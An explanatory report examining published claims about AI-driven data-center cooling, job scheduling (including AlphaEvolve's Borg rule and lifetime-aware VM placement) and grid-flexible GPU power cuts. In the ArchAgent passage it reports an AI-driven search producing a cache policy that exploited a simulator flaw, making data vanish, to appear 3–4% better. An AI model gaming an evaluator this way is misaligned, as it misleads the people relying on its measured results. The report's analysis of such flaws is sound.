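Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in one data-center region in 2021. Most of Meta's data centers cool their servers with outside air pushed through the building by large fans, and the software decides how much air to supply. Meta trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score, in a physics simulation of the building. The program started from real past conditions and tried different airflows, and the simulator calculated the resulting temperatures and energy use. The best choices became training data. The simulation let Meta cover rare weather without risking the servers.

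Meta reports average reductions of 20% in the supply fans' energy use and 4% in water use during the pilot. Its baseline is the airflow that the original building-management system would have set. This is better than comparing two years, because both airflows apply to the same weather and load. But the old system's calculation depends partly on the temperature near the servers, which the new software had changed. If less air made that area warmer, the old formula would have given a higher airflow, exaggerating the saving.

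Meta's reported 20% saving also covers only the supply fans' energy, and Meta gives no figure for PUE. Because fan power rises steeply with speed, moving only about 7% less air saves 20% of the fans' energy. Assuming supply fans use 3% as much energy as the servers, the saving would be 0.6% of the servers' energy use. In 2024 Meta was extending the system to its other existing data centers.

Equinix rents data-center space to other companies. Benitez (2026), in *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency*, reports that software saves the company 900 megawatt-hours a year at a Frankfurt site by adjusting the temperature and humidity of the airflow. The saving averages about 100 kilowatts, roughly what one rack of current accelerators draws. Benitez doesn't give the site's total consumption or explain how Equinix calculated the saving.

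Benitez reports annual PUE improvements of 10% at a Singapore site, but as with Google's 15%, it is unclear whether the percentage refers to PUE or to overhead. If the site started at a PUE of 1.50, a 10% cut in PUE would bring it to 1.35 and remove 30% of the overhead, while a 10% cut in overhead would bring it only to 1.45. Equinix was also spending $36 million to replace old equipment across 79 sites at the time, and Benitez doesn't say whether the Singapore and Frankfurt sites were among them. His claim that adaptive control has no built-in limit can't be right for energy, since the Frankfurt site's PUE of around 1.2 caps the gain at about 20%.

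### Phaidra and its customers

Gao later co-founded Phaidra, a company that sells AI control for cooling systems, and is its chief executive. Several operators have announced projects with Phaidra, but fewer have reported results. STT GDC, an operator based in Singapore, said in 2024 that it expected a pilot there to save 10% of cooling energy at first and perhaps 30% later. STT GDC's *ST Telemedia Global Data Centres Delivers on Responsible Scaling* (2026) gives a company-wide PUE of 1.44 for 2025 but no result for the pilot. Phaidra's *News & announcements* lists a pilot with Khazna Data Centers in the United Arab Emirates in February 2026 and a partnership with Aligned Data Centers in September.

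The most detailed recent claim is about Phaidra's software for liquid cooling, which carries heat away from densely packed accelerators. When a large training job starts, thousands of chips go from idle to full power within seconds. Conventional controllers respond only when a sensor detects warmer coolant, which takes three to five minutes, and by then the chips may have slowed down to avoid overheating. Operators guard against this by keeping the coolant colder than it usually needs to be. Phaidra's software instead monitors the racks' electrical power and adjusts the cooling in under ten seconds, before most of the heat has reached the coolant.

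Phaidra (2026) reports A/B tests on working clusters, including servers at CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out accelerators, and an Nvidia system training language models. The baseline was a conventional controller that engineers had tuned as well as they could, which makes the comparison fairer than one against a poorly tuned controller. The software reduced temperature overshoot, the amount by which coolant exceeds its target, by 75–80%. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* reports that temperature spikes shrank from 5–6°C to about 1°C. CoreWeave's *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers* confirms that the company uses AI agents to manage its cooling, and Phaidra says the two companies are extending them across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

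Steadier temperatures could add compute in two ways. An operator could run warmer coolant and use the chillers less, which would free electricity for more chips at a power-limited site. Chips that no longer slow down would finish more work, even at a chip-limited site. Phaidra describes moving power from cooling to computing as the next phase of the project. Its announcement includes no measured energy saving and no figure for how often the chips slowed down under either controller.

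## Google's report of a scheduling rule found by AlphaEvolve

Better cooling adds computing only at power-limited sites, but a better rule for placing jobs gets more from machines already running. The best-known example is the rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for Borg, Google's cluster scheduler. Google reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average. Google also published the rule, which shows how it ranks machines but isn't enough to work out how much it saves.

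### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve wrote a short piece of code, Google's engineers installed it, and Borg has used it since without calling a language model. AlphaEvolve itself doesn't run anything in the data center, unlike DeepMind's cooling controller.

To start a search, the user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an *evaluator*, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

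1. It picks a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as examples.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. One of Google's Gemini language models proposes an edit to the program.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it, often with cheap tests first so that bad programs fail early.
5. The program and its scores go into the database, and good programs become the starting points for later rounds.

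The database deliberately keeps a variety of programs, because a search that edits only its current best can get stuck.

The language model doesn't have to be right very often, because invalid candidates only waste time. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write rules for a compiler. More than 65% of the candidates were invalid when the model wrote complete rules, including the numerical settings, compared with 13% when a separate program chose the numbers. A flawed evaluator is a more serious problem than invalid candidates, because the search selects whatever scores well.

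Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, and performance fell each time. They ran these tests on two mathematical problems, not on scheduling. An early version of AlphaEvolve found the scheduling rule, and the model that wrote it was probably older than the Gemini 2.0 models they describe, because Borg was using the rule by May 2024, before Google released those models.

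### The scheduling task

Borg used to rely on hand-coded rules (Google DeepMind, 2023). AlphaEvolve started from the rule then in use for ranking machines. The new rule calculates a score for each machine from the processor capacity and memory that a job needs and the amounts of each that the machine has free. Borg favors the machine with the highest score. The rule does not use disk space, network capacity, or the job's likely running time, although Google's lifetime-aware scheduler for virtual machines does use running time.

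Borg excludes unsuitable machines before it scores the rest, so even a bad scoring rule can't place a job on a machine without enough memory. This makes the problem safe for automated search, since a mistake wastes capacity but doesn't produce an invalid placement.

Some valid placements are worse than others. In *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) compare two opposite approaches. "Worst fit" spreads jobs across all the machines. This leaves each machine room for sudden increases in load, but splits the free space into pieces too small for large jobs. "Best fit" fills machines as tightly as possible. This leaves some machines empty for large jobs, but the others have little spare capacity when a job needs more than its owner requested.

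Borg began with a form of worst fit. By 2015 its engineers had replaced this with a hybrid rule designed to reduce stranded resources. Verma and colleagues report that the hybrid rule packed jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit. Engineers had therefore already found some large improvements before Google applied AlphaEvolve to the problem.

### The rule and a worked example

The rule uses two ratios:

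c = processor capacity the job needs ÷ processor capacity free on the machine

m = memory the job needs ÷ memory free on the machine

Each ratio is at most 1 if the job fits in the free space. The score is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Scores are always negative, and the job goes to the machine whose score is closest to zero. The table shows the scores of four machines for a job that needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory.

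| Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score | Left after placing the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GB | 1.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 | Nothing |
| 40 | 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 | 36 processors, 144 GB |
| 40 | 80 GB | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.8 | 36 processors, 64 GB |
| 40 | 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 | 36 processors, 4 GB |

The terms m/c and c/m penalize imbalance. They add up to 2 when c equals m, meaning the machine's free processors and memory are in the same proportion as the job's needs. The sum rises to 2.5 when one ratio is twice the other, to 4.25 when it is four times the other, and to more than 8 when it is eight times the other, as in the last row. Putting the job on that machine would leave 36 processors with only 4 gigabytes of memory between them, and most would be stranded because few jobs could use them.

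The terms c and m on their own penalize fullness, since they grow as the job takes up more of the free space. As a result, the rule scores an emptier machine better than an exact fit. The machine in the first row would have nothing left over to be stranded, yet it scores worse than the machine with ten times as much room. It even scores worse than the one in the third row, whose free resources don't match the job's needs very well.

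This preference has a limit, because c and m add up to at most 2. If one ratio is more than about 3.7 times the other, the balance terms alone exceed 4, and the machine scores worse than an exact fit no matter how empty it is.

The rule is most useful for jobs with unusual needs. In 2015, 20% of Borg's lower-priority tasks requested less than a tenth of a processor. A task might need 0.1 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. The roomy machine in the second row scores −10.1 for this task, because it has too many free processors for its memory. A machine with 1 processor and 40 gigabytes free scores −2.2, so it gets the task. The 4-processor job could not have used any of that memory. The rule sends memory-heavy tasks to machines that have nearly run out of processors, and processor-heavy tasks to machines short of memory, so it uses capacity that would otherwise be stranded.

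Used alone, the rule would also put small jobs on completely empty machines, which operators want to keep for the largest jobs. But Borg combines it with what Novikov and colleagues call "other objectives," though they don't say how. Ling and colleagues explain that when Borg places virtual machines for Google's cloud customers, it applies its criteria one at a time, using each to break ties left by the one before. Packing comes near the end. If the AlphaEvolve rule has a similar position, it chooses only among machines that tie on more important criteria, and one of those criteria may already have protected the empty machines.

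It is also unclear how much of Google's work the rule places. Novikov and colleagues say that Google rolled it out to the entire fleet. But in December 2024, when the AlphaEvolve rule was already in production, Ling and colleagues described a different packing rule for cloud virtual machines. That rule, called Waste Minimization, is designed to leave free space in shapes that future jobs are likely to need. Both accounts can be true if the AlphaEvolve rule places mainly Google's own jobs, most of which did not run in virtual machines when Verma and colleagues described Borg.

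Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity. But it contains no fitted constants and treats processors and memory identically, so only the choice of terms in the formula can be tailored. Another operator could easily try the same formula but would have no particular reason to expect the same gain.

### From the simulator to the fleet

AlphaEvolve's evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centers that used historical snapshots of the jobs and machines across the fleet. Years earlier, Verma and colleagues described a Google simulator called Fauxmaster, which runs a complete copy of Borg's central control software with simulated machines attached. Engineers used it to work out, for example, how many more jobs of a certain type would fit. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether AlphaEvolve used Fauxmaster.

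After the search, Google tested the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen. A search through thousands of rules can find one that happens to suit the snapshots used in the search, and testing on new data helps to expose such a rule. If the test data came from a later period, as "recent" suggests, this test was harder than Gao's test of his PUE model, which used training and test readings from the same period. The new rule performed better than the existing one, and Google then installed it across the fleet.

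Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results. They say the rule continuously recovers, on average, 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, capacity that would otherwise be stranded. In their May 2025 announcement, they add that the rule had been in production for more than a year.

The 0.7% is a share of the whole fleet's resources, not of the stranded resources. If 10% of the fleet's resources had been stranded under the old rule, 9.3% would be stranded under the new one. A fleet of 500,000 servers would gain the equivalent of 3,500 servers. Borg manages machines in groups called cells, which typically had about 10,000 machines in 2015. A cell of that size would gain the equivalent of 70 machines.

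Google had a prediction from the simulator before it changed the fleet, and then checked the prediction against measurements. In that respect, this evidence is better than most of the evidence for AI-controlled cooling. But Novikov and colleagues don't publish the prediction, so readers can't tell how closely it matched the measurements.

### What Google has not published

Google doesn't define the resources in its 0.7% figure. The rule deals with both processors and memory, so a single percentage must combine them. The figure could mean that the rule recovers 0.7% of each or, if Google took a simple average, 1.4% of the memory and no processor capacity. Recovering only memory would help much less if an operator is short of processors.

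The word "recovers" could also mean that more jobs ran or that more jobs could have run. The measure of stranding that Ling and colleagues describe is about jobs that could have run. If Google measured the AlphaEvolve rule this way, the 0.7% is an estimate of room for more jobs, based partly on a simulation of the real fleet.

Any claim about resources that "would otherwise be stranded" also depends on an estimate of what the old rule would have done. Google could have obtained one in several ways:

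- It could have compared the fleet before and after the rollout. But the mix of jobs changes over time, and such a change could easily alter stranding by more than 0.7%.
- It could have run an A/B test by installing the rule in some cells before others. This would be the most convincing option, but once every cell used the new rule there would be nothing left to compare it with.
- It could have taken recent snapshots of the fleet and simulated the old rule on them. This could go on indefinitely, which would fit the claim that the gain is continuous, but the result would depend on the simulator.

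Novikov and colleagues don't say which method Google used, and they give no error range or dates for the measurements. The rule had been in use for "more than a year", but Google may have measured its effect for only part of that time. An average for the whole fleet could include cells where the new rule did worse than the old one.

Outsiders can't check the 0.7% figure because Google hasn't released the old rule, the snapshots or the simulator. Later Google publications don't help either. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) repeats the figure but adds no detail about where it came from.

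Google hasn't published how much compute the search used, but it was probably small compared with the gain. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of candidate programs and can spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating each one. At 100 compute-hours each, 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 compute-hours. If a compute-hour means an hour on one server, the 3,500 servers recovered in the hypothetical fleet would supply that much compute in about six days. Running the language model would take additional compute.

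The 0.7% figure is plausible. It is much smaller than the 3–5% that Borg's engineers had gained earlier with their own rule, as expected after years of further work on the same problem, although the two figures may not use the same measure. Google also had a practical reason to get the number right, since it has to plan how many servers to buy. But Google has not published its method, so the figure remains a company's estimate of its own saving.

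### Why Google chose code over a neural network

The main alternative was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would learn to place jobs by trying placements and receiving scores. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. They publish no results for the neural network, so the performance claim is hard to assess.

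The whole rule takes seven lines of code, so if Borg puts a job on a surprising machine, an engineer can calculate the scores by hand, as in the table above, and find out why. Engineers can also see the preference for emptier machines in the formula before they install it. A neural network might have the same preference, but they would have to discover it by testing.

Chen and colleagues report a numerical comparison for a different task, *inlining*, in which a compiler replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Good inlining choices can make the finished program smaller. On more than ten of Google's production programs, a rule written with AlphaEvolve reduced size by an average of 8.79% compared with the standard rule in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. The neural network Google was already using reduced it by 8.52%.

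Because the results are so close, the main argument for using code instead of the network is that code is easier to maintain. The network needs special machinery inside the compiler, whereas AlphaEvolve's rule is 143 lines of ordinary code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's hand-written rule. Chen and colleagues caution that a rule with several goals might not be as short as AlphaEvolve's.

### Processors, memory and accelerators

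The scheduling rule matches the proportions of processors and memory that jobs need with the proportions that machines have free. It has no term for accelerators, and placing a large training job on them is a different problem. Nothing Google has published about the rule shows that the company recovered any TPU time, although its phrase "compute resources" may suggest that it recovered 0.7% of that time.

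The 0.7% therefore shouldn't be entered in the goodput formula as an improvement in scheduling goodput, and Google's training compute shouldn't be multiplied by 1.007. The rule might help training indirectly by making room for more of the CPU jobs that prepare data, but Novikov and colleagues report no such effect. The 0.7% also shouldn't be added to the 1% cut in Gemini's training time from AlphaEvolve's faster kernel, because the savings are on different machines.

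### The infrastructure results of 2026

In a May 2026 follow-up, Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a core part of Google's infrastructure and list several new results, but no new figure for scheduling.

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and a *cache replacement* policy decides what to discard when the cache is full. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve found more efficient policies in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. This appears to refer to *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a system that uses AlphaEvolve to design parts of processors. Its best policy for Google's workloads let the simulated processor complete about 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than the best earlier policy.

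Gupta and colleagues obtained that result entirely in simulation. *ArchAgent v2* (2026), a follow-up about predicting which data a processor will need next, names the simulator as ChampSim, a common research tool. The final test used the same eleven workloads as the search but ran them for longer. Google tested the scheduling rule on unseen workloads, which is a more demanding test.

One of ArchAgent's earlier attempts shows how a flaw in a simulator can make a policy look better than it is. The simulator, ChampSim, can't correctly handle data that skips the cache on its way to main memory. It contains a check for this, but compiling the simulator for speed removes the check. ArchAgent produced a policy that made such data vanish, which greatly reduced the simulated memory's workload. The policy seemed to beat the best existing one by 3–4% until Gupta and colleagues found the flaw. On a real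 machine, losing data would quickly have caused obvious failures.

A measurement after deployment guards against errors of this kind, and Google reports one for the scheduling rule but not for the cache policies. Cache replacement policies are also part of a processor's design, so Google can't install a new one on its existing servers as it can a scheduling rule. Any gain would require new chips.

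Google also used AlphaEvolve on Spanner, its distributed database. Spanner stores new data in sorted files and later merges them in the background, so it writes the same data more than once. The ratio of data written to data submitted is its *write amplification*. AlphaEvolve improved the merging rules and reduced this ratio by 20%. If Spanner had been writing 10 gigabytes for every gigabyte submitted, for example, it would now write 8. This should leave storage drives with more capacity for other work and make them last longer. It probably saves some processor time too, but Google doesn't say how much, or how many fewer servers Spanner needs.

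Novikov and colleagues also say that AlphaEvolve provided insights for compiler methods that reduced software's storage needs by nearly 9%. The figure closely matches the 8.79% that Chen and colleagues report for inlining. If that is its source, the baseline was LLVM's standard rule, and Google's neural network had already achieved most of the saving. Replacing the network with AlphaEvolve's rule would make programs only about 0.3% smaller. Smaller programs don't necessarily run faster.

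Chen and colleagues found a program's speed harder to improve than its size. Running time varies from one run to the next and takes longer to measure than size, which is the same every time the program is compiled. Two searches using different Gemini models started from a rule that never inlined anything, and neither beat LLVM's standard rule. The second search ran for about a week.

Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that customers supply a starting program and an evaluator, which they can run on their own computers. Other data-center operators can therefore use AlphaEvolve, or a similar open system, to search for scheduling rules suited to their own jobs and machines. They would need a simulator accurate enough to serve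 as the evaluator, and Google's release doesn't include one for data centers.

None of the customers that Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius list reports using AlphaEvolve to schedule jobs in a data center. The closest case is Pebble, which used it to improve a model that predicts how fast GPUs will run AI systems under different settings. This cut the model's prediction error by 56%, which should help operators choose better settings, but Pebble doesn't report how much more work the GPUs did as a result.

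## Controlled trials in working data centers and cooling plants

Google hasn't said how it measured the gain from AlphaEvolve's rule, but it has described in detail its tests of another scheduling system, which places cloud customers' virtual machines using a model that predicts how long each one will run. Some of these were A/B tests that compared two halves of the same pool of servers. Researchers have also run controlled tests of cooling software, and a few published trials cover electrical power.

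### Predicting how long a virtual machine will run

A server becomes empty only when its last virtual machine exits. Ling and colleagues found that 88% of virtual machines on Google's cloud run for less than an hour, but the rest use 98% of the processor time. One long-running virtual machine can keep a server occupied for weeks after the others have exited. If every lifetime were known in advance, the scheduler could group virtual machines that will exit at about the same time, which would free whole servers.

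Google's model estimates machine lifetimes from Borg's data on each request, such as the machine's size, location and priority. It combines 2,000 small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. When it predicts that a machine will run for more than seven days, it is correct 99% of the time, but it misses 30% of the machines that run that long.

No model could be right every time, because two identical requests may come from customers with different plans. Even rare errors do a lot of damage. If the model mistakes a long-running machine for a short-lived one 1% of the time, then a server that has received 70 supposedly short-lived machines has a just over 50% chance (1 − 0.99⁷⁰) of having received at least one long-running machine. A scheduler that predicted each lifetime only once would keep treating that server as if it would soon be empty. Ling and colleagues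 suspect that this is why an earlier Microsoft scheduler was so sensitive to errors. Microsoft put a more cautious version into production instead.

Google's system therefore repeats its predictions, using the time a machine has already run as an extra input. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, a new machine has an expected lifetime of 0.2 days. If it is still running after one day, its predicted remaining lifetime is four days, and after seven days it is ten. The estimate rises because most short-lived machines have exited by then. Each prediction takes about nine millionths of a second, so Borg can repeat it often.

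### NILAS, LAVA and LARS

NILAS (Non-Invasive Lifetime Aware Scheduling) tries not to extend the time a server stays occupied. For each server that could take a new virtual machine, it calculates:

ΔT = the new machine's predicted exit time − the latest predicted exit time on the server, or 0 if this is negative

Suppose a new virtual machine is expected to run for 3 hours. Server A is expected to be empty in 1 hour, server B in 5 hours and server C in 40 hours. ΔT is 2 hours for A and zero for B and C, so NILAS ranks B and C equally, above A, and the ordinary packing rule chooses between them. Borg applies NILAS after all its more important criteria and just before the packing rule, so NILAS only breaks ties left by those criteria.

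Errors can still accumulate under NILAS. When a machine outlasts its prediction, the server's expected exit time moves later. NILAS can then place more long-running machines there, and some of those may overrun too.

LAVA (Lifetime Aware VM Allocation) deals with this by deliberately mixing lifetimes. It sorts virtual machines into four classes: under 1 hour, 1–10 hours, 10–100 hours and 100–1,000 hours. A server then goes through a cycle:

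1. An empty server takes the class of its first virtual machine. LAVA adds only machines of the same class until more than 90% of the server's processors or memory are in use.
2. As machines exit, LAVA fills the gaps with machines from shorter classes, which should leave before the original ones do.
3. When all the original machines have gone, the server drops one class, and the process repeats until it is empty.
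4. If the server misses its deadline, LAVA concludes that a prediction was wrong and moves the server up a class.

Moderate prediction errors are harmless because the classes are far apart. If a virtual machine predicted to run for 5 hours runs for 15, the error makes no difference on a server that will be busy for another 80 hours.

Google also empties some servers by moving their running virtual machines to other servers. LARS (Lifetime-Aware ReScheduling) moves the virtual machines with the longest remaining lifetimes first, because some of the others will exit before their turn comes.

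### Google's scheduling pilots

Google tested NILAS in five pools before using it more widely. The C2 family in the table gives each virtual machine a fixed portion of a server, while E2 machines share unused capacity.

| Pilot | Comparison | Change in share of servers empty | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, wave 1 | Half the pool against the other half | +2.3 points | p = 0.01 |
| C2, wave 2, first pool | Half the pool against the other half | +2.7 points | p < 0.01 |
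| C2, wave 2, second pool | Half the pool against the other half | +9.2 points | p < 0.01 |
| C2, wave 3 | Whole pool against a forecast | +4.9 points | 95% interval: 0.54 to 9.2 |
| E2, wave 1 | Whole pool against a forecast | +6.1 points | 95% interval: 1.9 to 10.0 |

A p-value of 0.01 means that a difference this large would appear by chance only 1% of the time if NILAS had no effect. The whole-pool pilots had no untreated half for comparison, so Google used a statistical method called CausalImpact to forecast from earlier data how many servers would have been empty without NILAS. The resulting intervals are wide. In the C2 pool, the true effect could have been anywhere from half a point to nine points.

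Google ran the whole-pool pilots partly because it can measure stranded capacity only for an entire pool. In the C2 pilot, NILAS reduced stranded processor capacity by 3% (95% interval: 0.49% to 5.5%) and stranded memory by 2% (0.23% to 3.8%). These reductions are better evidence of extra capacity than the number of empty servers is, but the pilot had no control group.

It is also not quite clear what the 3% refers to. If it means three percentage points of the pool's capacity, the pool gained 3% more usable processor capacity. If it means 3% of the stranded part, and 10% of the pool was stranded, the gain was only 0.3%. Ling and colleagues probably mean percentage points, because they introduce the figures by noting that reducing stranding by one point frees 1% of capacity, and they write "4.9%" for another result that their table gives in points.

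NILAS has been in production since early 2024. After Google installed it across the fleet for one family of virtual machines, the share of empty servers in that family rose by 4 percentage points. Google can use empty servers for customers who need a whole server, move them to other pools or switch them to a low-power mode.

The results for LAVA and LARS come only from simulation. In their summary, Ling and colleagues attribute the range of 2.3 to 9.2 points to all three systems, but the pilots tested only NILAS. In simulations of 24 C2 pools over seven weeks, LAVA increased the share of empty servers by an average of 6.5 points, NILAS by 6.1 and a version of Microsoft's method by 5.0. With perfect predictions, NILAS would have gained 9.5 points, so better predictions could help much more than switching from NILAS to LAVA. LARS avoided about 4.5% of moves, but that simulation used the exact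 time each machine would exit, and LARS would do worse with real predictions.

The simulator deserves some trust because it runs Borg's own scheduling code on recorded requests, and its estimates of processor use were within 1.59% of the real figures on average.

### A linear model for a server floor

A cooling test can't easily give half the servers in a room a different controller, because they share the same air and water. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of a controller on a server floor at a large data center. The controller managed the dozens of air-handling units that use chilled water to cool the air around the racks, while DeepMind's earlier systems controlled the plant that chills the water.

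Each unit has a fan and a water valve. The controller must keep the aisles in front of the servers below a temperature limit and maintain the pressure difference that draws cool air through the racks. The existing controllers, which engineers had tuned by hand, did this separately for each unit using nearby sensors. Some units could run at full capacity while others did little.

The new controller used one model of the whole floor:

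x[t] = A₁x[t−1] + … + A₅x[t−5] + B₁u[t−1] + … + B₅u[t−5] + C d[t−1]

In this equation, x stands for the temperatures and pressures, u for the fan speeds and valve positions, and d for the servers' power draw and the temperature of the incoming water, which the controller can't change. A, B and C are tables of weights that the software learns. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model predicts the next readings from the previous two and a half minutes. A linear model is accurate enough within the floor's narrow operating range, although real airflow isn't linear. Lazic and colleagues reduced the number of weights by assuming that each sensor responds only to units in nearby rows.

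To learn the weights, the software randomly adjusted every fan and valve for about three hours. It made only small changes and kept the settings within a range known from past operation to be safe. It then took control, and every 30 seconds it used new readings to plan a series of settings and applied only the first.

Three hours of random changes to the settings produced a better model than a week of ordinary records from the old controllers. The model trained on the week of records had 56 times as much data, but its settings cost 7% more. The old controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records didn't show what would happen if, for example, a fan ran faster. A third model was trained on three hours in which the software always chose the settings it predicted would be cheapest, and its settings cost 27% more. On NIPS's page of reviews, *Data center cooling using model-predictive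 control* (2018), one peer reviewer objected that the incoming water had been at a different temperature during the third model's test. However, the third model was also the most expensive when Lazic and colleagues compared only periods with similar water temperatures and server loads.

They then compared one day of the new controller with one week of the old ones, again grouping the readings by water temperature and load. The costs below are in arbitrary units.

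| Incoming water | Server load | Old controllers | New controller | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

The 18% saving is in the quantity that the new controller was designed to minimize, which includes the squares of the fan and valve settings. In dollars, the new controller was only 6% cheaper. A version that directly regulated the temperature in front of the servers, instead of the temperature of the air leaving each cooling unit, was about 9% cheaper.

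Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure would need longer experiments. A single day could have been unusual in ways that grouping by two conditions doesn't correct. The effect on computing would be small in any case. If air handling used 2% as much energy as the servers, cutting its use by 9% would free less than 0.2% more power for computing.

### Alternating days at two chiller plants

The best-designed cooling trials took place outside data centers. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes adapting the method DeepMind uses in Google's data centers and testing it in two commercial facilities, a university campus and a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The team ran the tests with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems.

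The software follows the same five-minute loop as DeepMind's data-center system, choosing among about 100,000 combinations of settings for the chiller plant. It sometimes tries a less certain option to learn more, and it retrains itself every day.

At each facility, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each handover, when the building and its water were still affected by the previous controller. They also compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. DeepMind's published account of its 2016 test doesn't mention either precaution.

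The AI used 9% less energy than Trane's controller at one facility and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned its controller before the tests, so the savings at a typical plant might be larger. Luo and colleagues give no confidence interval for either figure.

The saving grew during the trial, possibly because of extra training data, which Google credited for a similar rise in its own plants. Luo and colleagues suggest it may also have grown because they fixed software faults along the way and because cooler autumn weather left more room for savings.

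The AI saved the most energy when the weather was cool and the cooling load was low. On hot days with heavy loads, the equipment ran near full capacity, so the software had fewer options. Since those days determine how many chips a power-limited site can run all year, the average saving would overstate how many chips the site could add.

Data centers also differ from these buildings in other ways, such as their steadier cooling load, and it isn't obvious whether this would make the saving larger or smaller. If the 9–13% saving did carry over to all the cooling at the site with a PUE of 1.12, it would free 0.4–0.5% more power for computing. DeepMind's figure of 40% would free 1.6% more.

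### Cutting a GPU cluster's power on request

Emerald AI, a startup, sells software that reduces a cluster's power use when the electricity grid is under strain. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, report a trial on 256 Nvidia A100 GPUs at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona. The software can limit the power of each GPU, pause a job, or give the job fewer GPUs. Each job has a label that sets how much of its speed it may lose, averaged over three to six hours:

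- **Flex 0:** none
- **Flex 1:** up to 10%
- **Flex 2:** up to 25%
- **Flex 3:** up to 50%

On May 1 and May 3, 2025, as demand on the local grid peaked, the software cut the cluster's power by 25% and held it there for three hours. Colangelo and colleagues ran 33 experiments in all, with 212 jobs. They report that the software met its power target every time and that no job slowed by more than its label allowed.

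The jobs still lost work. In one of the test mixes, 26 of the 32 servers ran training or fine-tuning jobs labeled Flex 2 or Flex 3, and the other six ran inference labeled Flex 0. The entire cut had to come from the training and fine-tuning jobs. On May 1 the software paused some jobs and took GPUs away from others, and on May 3 it paused some and slowed the chips. Colangelo and colleagues show that each job stayed within its limit, but they don't report how much work the cluster lost overall.

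The trial shows that the software can reduce power, even without a control group, because a cluster's power use would not fall by exactly 25% on request by chance. It is weaker evidence that customers would accept the arrangement. The researchers chose the labels themselves, with advice from industry partners, and measured in advance how each job would respond to less power.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, harder trial in London, which took place in December 2025 according to New Energy World's *AI enables data centre demand flexibility in UK-first trial* (2026). The trial used 96 newer GPUs, which drew about 130 kilowatts together with the rest of their equipment. The software had no advance information on when jobs would start or finish, and some requests for power cuts came without warning. Over five days, the software met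 more than 200 power targets. In one test it cut power by about 30% within 40 seconds, and in others it held cuts of 10–40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed while the software slowed or delayed the rest.

Williams and colleagues also moved some inference from a cluster in Virginia to one in Illinois. When they limited the Virginia GPUs, a load balancer sent some of the requests to Illinois, which would have made users in Virginia wait about 30 milliseconds longer for a response to begin. A benchmarking program generated the requests, although they call them live traffic. Moving work between sites requires spare GPUs at the second site, which an operator may not have during a chip shortage.

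The clusters in these trials were tiny. At their usual limit of 400 watts each, the Phoenix GPUs would draw about 100 kilowatts, a thousandth of the power of a 100-megawatt site. A large site may also run a single training job across most of its chips, which would leave few lower-priority jobs to pause.

### From flexible demand to a larger grid connection

Cutting power makes a cluster do less work, so power cuts can add computing only indirectly. Grid planners normally assume that a data center will need its full power even when the grid is most strained. If the data center's operator can promise to use less at those times, the grid operator may be able to connect it sooner or give it a larger supply.

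Suppose the local grid has only 100 megawatts to spare at its annual peak. A site that can cut its demand by 25% could draw 133 megawatts the rest of the time, because 75% of 133 is 100. If the grid operator asked for the full cut for 200 hours a year, the site would lose only 0.6% of its annual energy. Its energy supply would still be almost a third larger than that of a 100-megawatt site, a far bigger gain than any cooling controller could produce at an efficient site.

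To use the extra power, however, the operator would have to buy a third more chips. The software doesn't get more work out of existing hardware. At a site limited by its number of chips, it would slightly reduce output in return for a connection the operator didn't need.

Colangelo and colleagues take the 200 hours from studies that estimate this much flexibility could make room for up to 100 gigawatts of new data centers in the United States. They describe 200 hours as far less than 1% of the time, but it is 2.3% of a year.

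National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* predicts that the approach will let the company connect large new customers more quickly. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, argues that flexible data centers could fit into gaps in existing grid capacity. Both organizations took part in the London trial, and their claims are about future connections.

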